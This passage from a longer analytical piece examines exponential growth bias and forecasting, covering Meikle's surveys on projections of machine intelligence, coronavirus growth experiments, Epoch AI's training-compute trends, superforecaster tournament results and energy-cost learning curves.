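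A forecaster who expects growth to slow can include the slowdown in the calculation instead of lowering the final figure by intuition. Schonger and Sele's results suggest that this is worth the effort, since people badly misjudge the effect of a change in the growth rate. Suppose a technology quadruples every year, but the forecaster expects it to only double each year from the sixth year on. Over ten years it would grow by a factor of 4^5 × 2^5, or about 33,000, compared with about a million without the slowdown. The assumed slowdown may be wrong, but other people can see it and argue with it.

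## When people are shown what their own assumptions imply

In Study 4 of his dissertation, Meikle did the compounding for his participants and asked whether they believed the result. He recruited 802 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them 10 cents each. They read that "intelligence" meant the ability to accomplish complex goals, and picked one of six statements, in which either humans or computers were a hundred, a thousand or a million times more intelligent than the other. They then chose how much more intelligent computers become each year: 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250%. A second group answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

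The survey projected each participant's two answers fifty years ahead. In Meikle's example, a participant thinks that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improve by 50% a year. Over fifty years, computers would improve by a factor of 1.5^50, or about 638 million, making them about 638,000 times more intelligent than humans. The survey rounded this to 600,000, and the participant rated their agreement with the resulting statement from 1 to 7.

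The growth rate makes an enormous difference. For someone who starts with humans 1,000 times ahead, the five options lead to these results:

| Yearly improvement | Growth in fifty years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6-fold | Humans still about 600 times ahead |
| 25% | 70,000-fold | Computers 70 times ahead |
| 50% | 638 million-fold | Computers 638,000 times ahead |
| 100% | 1.1 quadrillion-fold | Computers 1.1 trillion times ahead |
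| 250% | 1.6 octillion-fold | Computers 1.6 septillion times ahead |

With so few options, the projection could be far from what a participant assumed. Someone who thought computers improve by 40% a year would probably have chosen 50%, the nearest option. But growth of 40% puts computers only about 20,000 times ahead, so this person would have had to judge a figure thirty times too high.

### Rejection or mild agreement

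Meikle predicted that people would accept the rate of progress and then reject what followed from it, because they don't want machines to surpass them. They should mind less about machines surpassing chimpanzees. These are the average ratings, on a scale where 4 is the midpoint:

| Participants | Compared with humans | Compared with chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| All 802 | 4.29 | 4.54 |
| The 318 who chose 50% or more | 4.31 | 4.89 |

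Both differences are statistically significant and in the direction Meikle predicted. People agreed less about humans than about chimpanzees, but all four averages are above the midpoint. On average, people leaned slightly towards agreeing even when the statement was that computers would be hundreds of thousands of times more intelligent than humans.

Some participants rejected the projection, but most did not. If the ratings were distributed roughly in a bell curve, their spread implies that about a third of the people who chose high growth rates disagreed with the result for humans, compared with a little under a fifth for chimpanzees.

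The overall difference is also small. A randomly chosen person who read about chimpanzees has about a 54% chance of being more willing to agree than a randomly chosen person from the other group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Among people who chose high growth rates, the chance is about 60%.

The gap is wider in the second row because agreement rose for chimpanzees, not because it fell for humans. If the two groups were about the same size, the averages imply that the 484 people who chose 1% or 25% agreed almost equally for humans and chimpanzees (about 4.28 and 4.31). Yet at 25% growth, computers overtake humans by a wide margin from most of the starting points. If people simply disliked the idea of being overtaken, these 484 should have agreed noticeably less for humans than for chimpanzees.

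People may have agreed more about chimpanzees because they already believed computers were ahead of them. For those participants, the projection only extended a lead they had just affirmed. Meikle doesn't report how many people chose each starting point, so it is hard to separate this explanation from motivated reasoning. He also presumed, without asking participants, that they would find it more unpleasant for computers to surpass humans than chimpanzees.

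### Reasons to doubt a fifty-year projection

Participants said how fast computers become more intelligent each year, but the projection also relied on Meikle's assumption that this rate would stay the same for fifty years. Someone could choose 50% and expect the improvement to stop after twenty years. Computers would then end up about three times as intelligent as humans, and this person would be right to disagree with a projection of 600,000 times.

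The meaning of the figure is also unclear. Computing speed has a unit, but nobody knows how to tell whether one thing is 600,000 times better than another at accomplishing complex goals. Meikle acknowledges that some participants may not have thought that humans and computers belong on the same scale of intelligence.

Even researchers who have measurements disagree about how long growth in AI capabilities will last. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that it had already passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow. New models have since continued the trend. METR's data covered about seven years in a definite unit, whereas Study 4 asked people to accept fifty years of growth in something that nobody can measure.

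A person who finds the result of a calculation unbelievable can reasonably go back and change one of the assumptions behind it. In Study 4, participants could not change their answers or explain their disagreement. A low rating could reflect motivated reasoning, with participants refusing to face an unpleasant conclusion, but it could also mean that they had decided 50% was too high or that they expected growth to slow.

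Every participant saw the calculated result before giving a rating, so Study 4 did not measure whether the calculation changed anyone's mind. To find out, Meikle would have needed another group who chose a starting point and a growth rate and then estimated the outcome themselves. If those people had expected computers to be ten times ahead, for example, mild agreement with 600,000 would have been a large change of opinion. The calculation might therefore have been very persuasive or made no difference.

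### Good news and bad news about the same technology

In Meikle's next study, Study 5, 639 people rated four predictions about technology after writing a paragraph about how they would feel if each came true. The study did not involve growth rates or calculation. One group read plain predictions, for example that all cars on the road will be self-driving by 2040. A second group read versions with a pleasant consequence (people can sleep or watch films on the way), and a third read versions with an unpleasant one (humans may no longer drive).

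Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain predictions, 4.15 for the pleasant versions and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. Making a prediction unpleasant lowered agreement by about half a point, but making it pleasant did not raise it. This time, the average for the unpleasant versions was below the midpoint.

But each added consequence is also a further claim that may be false. A person can believe that computers will be capable of most human tasks by 2060 and still doubt that this will create "mass unemployment", since new jobs might appear. The pleasant consequences were also extra claims, and they did not lower agreement, which supports Meikle's explanation. However, some of them were easier to believe: a passenger in a self-driving car can watch a film, whereas a ban on human drivers would require a new law.

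Study 6 brought growth rates back. Meikle told 909 people that, by some estimates, computers and robots would affect 50,000 of the 125 million jobs in the United States by 2018. The number would then rise by 50,000 jobs, by 10% or by 50% every year. Half of the versions described computers helping people in their jobs and leading to prosperity, and the other half described computers replacing them and leading to poverty. Participants rated a statement that this would apply to essentially all jobs by a certain year:

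| Growth | Year in the statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 jobs a year | 4516 | 3.99 |
| 10% a year | 2101 | 3.76 |
| 50% a year | 2055 | 3.63 |

The study's last date, 2055, is wrong. At 50% a year, 50,000 jobs would grow to 125 million by 2038 and to about 164 billion by 2055. The error put the date for the fastest growth rate 17 years too late.

Participants agreed more with the desirable statements (4.09) than with the aversive ones (3.48), and slightly less when growth was fast than when it was slow. Meikle had predicted that these two effects would reinforce each other, making people especially reluctant to accept unwelcome results of fast growth, but the interaction was not statistically significant. The sample may have been too small, as he suggests. But Study 6 was designed mainly to test for this interaction, and without it there is little evidence that motivated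 reasoning makes exponential growth bias worse.

The dates seem to have had surprisingly little influence. Participants who accepted the stated growth rate should have agreed equally with all three statements, since each date supposedly followed from it. Those who relied on their own expectations should have been much more willing to believe that something would happen by 4516 than by 2055. But moving the deadline by almost 2,500 years changed average agreement by only 0.36 points, less than the 0.61-point difference between the desirable and aversive versions. That larger difference is also hard to interpret, because helping people with every job is a much weaker claim than replacing them in every job.

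According to the University of Kansas, participants in both experiments in Meikle and Bonner's 2024 article rejected unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The university's account gives no average ratings, so "reject" could again mean that people agreed less with unwelcome results than with others. In one sample question, participants were asked to imagine AI equalling human intelligence in twenty years and to say how positive they felt about that future. This improves on Study 4, in which the researchers only assumed what people wanted.

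### How much wishful thinking explains

Motivated reasoning is most common when the facts are ambiguous, as the University of Kansas article notes. Meikle gives the example of someone whose lifetime risk of cancer is 40%, but who estimates it at 20% because they have been healthy so far. A forecast of machine intelligence fifty years ahead is more ambiguous than that, which leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking. Because people can also have honest doubts about such a forecast, the same ambiguity makes wishful thinking harder to prove.

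Meikle also cites a Gallup poll in which most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, but not their own. Most of them could be right on both counts, because if AI eliminated one job in five, four out of five people would keep theirs.

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* provides better evidence that people's attitudes affect their reasoning about AI. It describes two preregistered experiments with German citizens, in which participants' attitudes towards AI caused substantial motivated reasoning in all three policy areas tested. According to the article, this limits what policymakers can achieve by presenting the benefits of AI as objective facts. Attitudes could also limit the effect of showing people a growth calculation, although the experiments were about public policy, not forecasts.

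### When a better estimate did change opinions

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested whether better estimates of exponential growth could change Americans' opinions about the coronavirus epidemic. In the first study in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the previous days' cases, and conservatives made larger errors than liberals. But conservatives also overestimated cases for the first three days by even more than liberals did, so they were not simply playing down the epidemic.

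In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine the virus spreading at a steady pace, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates of recent cases followed the true curve more closely than those of a control group, and they supported social distancing more. However, the control group had not read the doubling time, so the message might have worked because participants learned that the virus was spreading quickly, not because it corrected how they thought about growth.

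The third study avoided this problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. All participants then predicted the number of cases fifteen days ahead. The control group did so in one step, while the others first made estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Each step was one doubling, so anyone who could double a number could work out the answer.

The group that worked in steps gave final estimates 173% higher than the control group's and was more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Levy and Tasoff's model, in which people correctly estimate growth over a single period, predicts a large effect. Someone with an α of 0.57 who guessed in one step would expect cases to grow about 12-fold over five doublings. Working through the doublings one at a time gives 32-fold growth, which is also about 173% higher.

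Lammers and colleagues found that the higher estimates statistically accounted for the increase in support. Participants who worked in steps also spent more time picturing the epidemic getting worse, which could have increased their support too. The article reports that the difference in support was statistically significant, but not how large it was.

The calculation was persuasive but not a good forecast. Doubling every three days would have meant a 25-fold increase in cases between 25 March and 8 April 2020, but recorded American cases rose about eightfold. Distancing itself probably helped slow the growth, so people who supported it because of the higher figure were not necessarily wrong to do so.

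People who understand exponential growth better do not always behave differently. Tranter and Vittert (2020), in *Understanding exponential growth amid pandemic*, surveyed people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States and found that those who understood it better were no more likely to practise social distancing. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because a person can understand exponential growth in general without applying it to the virus, and can support a policy without following it.

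### Why the epidemic was different

The coronavirus experiments show that people sometimes accept unwelcome results. Almost no one could have wanted cases to multiply, but participants who worked through the growth gave higher estimates and changed their views on policy. So a general reluctance to accept bad news cannot fully explain the ratings in Meikle's studies.

The epidemic forecast was much easier to believe. It covered fifteen days and five doublings, while Meikle's example covers fifty years and about 29 doublings. Cases can also be counted, and participants could have seen in the news how quickly they had been rising. Lammers and colleagues suggest that personal relevance and media coverage made people more ready to understand exponential growth. In Study 4, people picked a growth rate for intelligence from a list, and nobody could look up the true rate.

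People could also do something about the epidemic. A high forecast gave them a reason to support distancing, which might prevent the forecast from coming true. Meikle's participants had no comparable way to respond to the prospect of computers surpassing them, and they may have found it easier to doubt a threat they could not influence than to accept it. No experiment has tested this explanation for the difference.

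Meikle asked how strongly people agreed with a number, whereas Lammers and colleagues compared the opinions of people who had worked through the growth with those of people who hadn't. Only the second design can show that working through the growth changes opinions.

A similar experiment on AI involved no calculation. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned American adults to read different timelines for the development of AI that could threaten jobs. Those who read that the breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that they were distant. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the number of participants as 2,440 and reports that Menon and Zhang call people's beliefs about automation "stubborn". Menon and Zhang gave participants a finished conclusion, which a sceptical reader can dismiss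 as just another prediction, whereas the Americans who worked out the growth of the epidemic in three-day steps had produced the alarming number themselves.

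## Extrapolating AI training compute, and what forecasters said

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, suits calculation much better than the "intelligence" that Meikle's participants had to imagine. It has a unit, outsiders can estimate it, and it has grown roughly exponentially since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power, money and data behind AI, last updated the page in November 2026.

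### Finding the rate

A forecaster can roughly check the fivefold figure against four models that set records for training compute, using Epoch AI's estimates of the number of operations in each training run.

| Model | Release | Operations | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 25.3 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 25.7 |
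| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 26.7 |

The straight line that best fits the logarithms climbs by 0.63 a year, which means a yearly factor of 10^0.63, or about 4.3.

Epoch AI's trend line rises by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or about fivefold, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. It tracks the five largest language models at any time, not only the record-holders. GPT-3 was the largest model of its day, so a line that starts there starts high and rises less steeply. Neither method is wrong, but over five years, growth of 4.3-fold a year multiplies compute by about 1,500, while fivefold growth multiplies it by about 3,100.

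### Five years ahead

The table shows what that interval means after five years, and what people would expect if they ignored compounding or had the average accuracy of Levy and Tasoff's unaided students (α = 0.65).

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Correct result | α = 0.65 | No compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 6.0 months | 1,024-fold | 229-fold | 16-fold |
| Fivefold | 5.2 months | 3,125-fold | 612-fold | 21-fold |
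| Sixfold | 4.6 months | 7,776-fold | 1,395-fold | 26-fold |

Ignoring compounding is by far the worst mistake here, and a spreadsheet corrects it completely. But it doesn't remove uncertainty about the growth rate, which makes the highest correctly compounded result 7.6 times the lowest. That gap is larger than the error of a person with α = 0.65, whose estimate is too low by a factor of about five at fivefold growth.

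Extrapolating from Grok 4 gives between 5 × 10^29 and 4 × 10^30 operations for the largest training run of mid-2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of the report, which is near the bottom of this range.

The starting value needs as much care as the rate. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, a year after its release. At fivefold annual growth, some company should by then have completed a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Perhaps one did and published too little for anyone to estimate the run's size, or perhaps growth had slowed. A forecaster who overlooks Grok 4's release date and treats it as the record for December 2026 leaves out 17 months of growth, nearly a factor of ten if the trend held.

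### Testing for a bend

Epoch AI analysed models released up to May 2024 to test whether the growth rate had changed. It compared a steady exponential with three alternatives: an exponential whose rate changes at some date, one that also jumps at that date, and a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising. Because a more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, Epoch AI compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra flexibility. It also repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamplings of the data to check whether the result depended on a few models.

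For notable AI models as a whole, no alternative was reliably better than steady growth of about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. But for frontier models, which Epoch AI defines as those that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, a change in the growth rate around 2018 gave a better score in every resampling.

How much the growth slowed depends on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included. Both models played the board game Go, used most of their training compute to simulate games, and were unusually large for 2017. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out.

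| Frontier models included | Yearly growth | Five years of it |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2010, at one steady rate | 5.3-fold | about 4,200-fold |
| After 2018, leaving out the two AlphaGo models | 4.2-fold | about 1,300-fold |
| After 2018, with the AlphaGo models in the data | 3.3-fold | about 390-fold |

All three rates come from the same database, and the results are calculated correctly. The highest result is more than ten times the lowest because the rates are based on different selections of years and models. Epoch AI says it is not confident in its interpretation, and recommends summarizing the growth as four- to fivefold a year.

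It also checked what this summary would have predicted for GPT-4. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, fourfold growth a year gives 1 × 10^25 operations by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. This test favors the summary, because GPT-4 was among the models used to produce it. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI finds a rate of 3.2 for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models, which would have given 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Even the lower of these is closer to the estimate than a straight-line projection. Someone who assumed fourfold growth but did not compound it would have expected about 3 × 10^24, a seventh of the estimate.

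The newer fivefold figure suggests that growth did not slow much after May 2024, but a six-year average can hide a recent change. For example, five years of 5.3-fold annual growth followed by one year of threefold growth average 4.8-fold a year, which rounds to five.

### Money, chips and power

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year, while each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance every year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute, so most of that growth comes from higher spending. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at the same pace, compute would rise about sevenfold in five years instead of 3,125-fold.

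Growing 3.5-fold a year for five years multiplies the cost by 525, so a run that costs $500 million now would then cost about $260 billion. This agrees with Epoch AI, which expects the largest models of 2030 to require "hundreds of billions of dollars". Epoch AI argues that companies could justify the expense if AI can automate a significant share of work, and that the revenue of AI companies, which was tripling every year at the time, would pass hundreds of billions before 2030. But the cost would grow faster than revenue, so after five years the largest run would take up about twice as large a share of revenue.

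Chip production is growing even more slowly. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can outpace production for a while if the leading companies take a larger share of the world's chips. But if training compute grows fivefold a year and chip production 2.5-fold, that share has to double every year, so a run that uses 3% of the world's AI chips today would need 96% of them in five years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* makes the same point about the companies' overall computing power, whose growth may depend on total chip production within a few years. With capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year, a faster build-out "would require dramatic economic changes".

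According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, the duration of leading training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing, annual compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. One year at the old rate and four at the new one would multiply compute by about 800. The slowdown could be larger, because Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer training, or developers might avoid it by using more chips.

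A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so forecasters can partly check in advance how power and construction will limit training compute. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, each of which can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If a company used the whole site for one nine-month run starting in December 2026, and got 40% of the theoretical speed, the run would complete about 1.4 × 10^28 operations. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 implies 1.6 × 10^28 for September 2027, so existing equipment could nearly keep up with the trend until then.

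The next step looks harder. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The same kind of run there would finish in October 2028 with 3.5 × 10^28 operations, but by then the trend would reach more than 9 × 10^28. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the trends "appear set to continue through 2030". For that to happen, developers would need sites larger than Hyperion, or several sites training one model together.

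### From compute to ability

Epoch AI calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade to larger scale. But the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while compute has grown exponentially.

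The right way to extrapolate this index is to add the same amount every year. At 14 points a year, five more years would add 70 points, and compounding the yearly percentage gain would give too high a figure. The relationship between compute and points can also change. The index has risen 14 points a year only since OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI puts the gain at 6 points a year for models that do not reason. The change of method therefore more than doubled the pace of improvement, and nobody could have calculated that from the growth in compute.

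### What forecasters expected in 2022

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* takes its forecasts of spending on the largest AI experiment from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing, and could calculate as much as they liked.

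Rose Hadshar wrote up the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. The superforecasters' median forecast for spending in 2024 was $35 million. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar calculates that their medians imply spending would double every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050, which puts the 2050 median at about $300 million. A comment under Hadshar's *Who’s right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives the 2030 median as $100 million.

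For comparison, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* cites an Epoch AI range of 34% to 91% a year for future growth in spending, based on past trends. Here is where those rates would lead from the superforecasters' own starting point:

| | 2024 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | $35 million | $100 million | about $300 million |
| 34% growth a year | $35 million | $200 million | $71 billion |
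| 91% growth a year | $35 million | $1.7 billion | $750 trillion |

The superforecasters' figures lie almost exactly on a straight line, with spending rising by about $11 million a year until 2030 and about $10 million a year after that. This is growth of 19% a year at first and less than 6% later. The experts started higher, with a median of $60 million for 2024, but *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports implied growth of only 5.7% a year for their low forecast and 19.5% for their high forecast.

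The straight line could reflect either exponential growth bias or an expectation that growth would slow. Growth does have to slow at some point, since the $750 trillion in the bottom row of the table is several times the world's yearly economic output. But large companies can raise the sum in the middle row, which is still more than 200 times the superforecasters' figure.

Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed, so the superforecasters' median for 2024 was already too low when they submitted it. Nobody outside OpenAI could easily have known this at the time. But their forecasts for later years also look too low. Grok 4 used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Even if a dollar bought three times as much compute by 2025, a run of that size would have cost roughly $400 million that year, more than the superforecasters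 expected for 2050.

### Reading the teams' reasons

Each team had to write a summary of its arguments, and Hadshar quotes from many of them. These summaries are better evidence than the forecasts of whether the forecasters could calculate compound growth.

Some teams could clearly calculate exponential growth. Another question asked how much more efficiently AI developers would train image-recognition programs than in 2012, when the program AlexNet set the standard. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years. Team 340 correctly calculated that the same pace would bring a further 8.7-fold improvement from 2020 to 2024 (44^(4/7) is 8.7) and 222-fold by 2030, for total improvements since 2012 of 382-fold and 9,768-fold. Linear extrapolation would have given a total of about 70-fold for 2024. Team 337 objected that "a rate of 44X is often very hard to sustain", as if the seven-year total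 were a rate, when the yearly factor was only 1.7.

The superforecasters stayed fairly close to the trend on this question. Efficiency had been doubling about every 16 months, and their medians for 2024 and 2030 imply a doubling every 19 months. So they could project exponential growth, at least when they had a published figure for the past rate.

The teams disagreed about whether spending on training was growing. Team 337 wrote that the cost of training "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years", and pointed out that Google's PaLM, from 2022, had cost about as much as the much older AlphaZero. Starting from $10 million in spring 2022, growth of 34% to 91% a year gives between $22 million and $58 million by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million is well inside that range. Calculating growth would hardly have changed their answer for 2024,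 because they lacked the cost of a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

Team 341 did compound the spending trend, but rejected the result. It used a steep trend from 2018, which would have put the largest experiment at $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion by 2021 and at $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. Hadshar quotes the team as objecting that GPT-3 "was only $4.6mn" and that $200 billion was beyond the total budget of even the biggest companies. The team was right to reject the projection. In 2018, OpenAI had reported that the compute of the largest runs was doubling every 3.6 months, about tenfold a year, but later analyses with more data found a doubling time of about six months. Still, the failure of a tenfold trend does not imply that spending will stay flat, and the team could have estimated a slower rate.

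Most of the other arguments were about why spending would level off. Team 336 thought that "the days of 'easy money' may be over" and that a shortage of text would keep models small. It expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to hold costs down, and perhaps reduce them after 2030. Someone in team 340 suggested that researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon spend more sensibly. These are judgements about whether growth will last, and several were reasonable in the autumn of 2022, when technology companies were cutting costs. Cheaper chips have not held costs down, because companies responded to lower prices by buying far more compute.

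This does not show that the forecasters were free of exponential growth bias. Hadshar reports that many of them estimated the current cost and then applied "a modest multiplier". Choosing a multiplier for 28 years ahead relies on intuition, much like guessing a future bank balance. If someone expects spending to grow by 20% a year, the correct multiplier is about 165, so choosing ten would be a large error. But the teams' summaries do not include the growth rates that forecasters had in mind.

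In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated that by 2040 a company might be willing to pay about $100 billion to train an AI that could transform the economy, and worked backwards to the growth in spending this required. She forecast that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every 2.5 years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy. In 2022 she became somewhat less confident in the $1 billion figure. If the largest run of 2025 cost around $400 million, her forecast was 2.5 times too high. If the largest run of 2024 cost even $100 million, the superforecasters' median for the end of that year was too low by a larger factor. That cost is plausible because in 2023 Gemini Ultra had already used 2.5 times as much compute as GPT-4.

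Some readers of Hadshar's comparison were harsher. One commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* was "honestly baffled" by the spending forecasts, given that Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as compute. Another replied that the tournament took place before ChatGPT and before Microsoft's much larger investment. The first commenter also made an easy mistake with growth rates by extending the superforecasters' high-end forecast at a constant doubling time. He got $140 million for 2032, but their actual high-end figure for 2030 was $250 million. They had expected growth to be fast at first and slower later, which a single doubling time can't show.

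### How the forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* compares the results with the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
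| Score reached on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Improvements in the same language models produced all of the results, so the four failures are not independent. They also provide little evidence about compounding. A test score cannot be projected like a bank balance, if only because it stops at 100%.

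The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected equipment to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. These large overestimates are evidence against the idea that forecasters underestimate every fast-growing technology because they neglect compounding.

The Institute also compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The group median did better than most individuals and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The overall score is little evidence of how trend extrapolation performs when something quadruples every year, because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that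 change slowly. A rule that predicts no change also does well on such questions.

Comparing the forecasters with each other would be more informative, and Hadshar reports that those who extended the past rate of improvement in training efficiency made forecasts above the median. But they chose that method themselves, and people who extrapolate may follow AI more closely than others, or may already expect rapid progress and find that the trend matches their view. Because the organisers did not randomly assign anyone to calculate, the tournament results cannot show how much calculating changed a forecast.

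### A scorecard from 2026

Todd's October 2026 scorecard covers later forecasts, many of them from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. Todd served on that panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
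| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two test forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous maths problem by the end of 2027. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who assumed that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers considered extreme, also holds up well. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, and in September 2026 the largest AI company was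 earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

The forecasts missed by very different amounts. The revenue forecast was about five months late, and revenue is something people can count and whose past growth they can look up. The mathematics forecast was 28 years late, and the researchers had nothing to compound because no growth curve led up to that event. Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth, so they did not underestimate everything.

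Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That choice of rate turned out too cautious. His other error was closer to exponential growth bias. He had not fully appreciated that on a logarithmic curve, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

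This writer follows AI for a living, knew the curve was logarithmic and had every tool he wanted, but still treated a doubling as a gain of two points. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. By then he also knew the faster trend had continued, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reading the curve correctly.

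## Trend calculations against expert judgement on energy costs

Research on energy costs allows a more direct comparison of calculated forecasts with experts' forecasts than the tournament did. Between 2007 and 2016, researchers repeatedly surveyed experts about the future cost of solar panels, wind turbines and similar equipment. A formula can project the same costs from past figures, and enough time has passed to compare some forecasts of both kinds with the actual costs.

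### Two formulas for falling costs

Forecasters mostly use one of two formulas. Under Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Gordon Moore of Intel originally predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, but researchers now apply the law to any technology that gets cheaper exponentially. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

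According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025), a battery pack for an electric vehicle cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2024. The price has fallen by 28% with every doubling of cumulative production, and production has grown by 60% a year. At that pace, production doubles about every 18 months, or 3.4 times in five years. Wright's law therefore gives a 2029 price of 100 × 0.72^3.4, or about $33. A fall of 28% every 18 months is about 20% a year, so Moore's law gives 100 × 0.8^5, also about $33.

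The forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law agree because production is growing exponentially. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found roughly exponential growth in production for almost all of the 62 technologies they studied, and the two laws forecast costs almost equally well. The forecasts differ when production slows. If cumulative battery production grew by only 20% a year, it would double 1.3 times by 2029. Wright's law would then give $65, while Moore's law would still give $33.

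A forecaster who uses Wright's law therefore has to forecast production too. Tests on past data can hide this difficulty. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) tested the law on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers using actual later production figures, which nobody would have known at the time.

The battery article also projects a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2050, which it describes as the result of combining the two trends. But if both trends continued unchanged until then, the price would be about 30 cents. Reaching $27 takes four doublings, or six years at the current pace, so the projection must assume that production growth slows sharply, and that assumption affects the result far more than the arithmetic does.

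### Six technologies in 2019

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared calculated and expert cost forecasts for six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. The expert forecasts came from structured surveys of specialists, called elicitations, and the calculated ones came from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law. Meng and colleagues made forecasts from various starting years and compared them with costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

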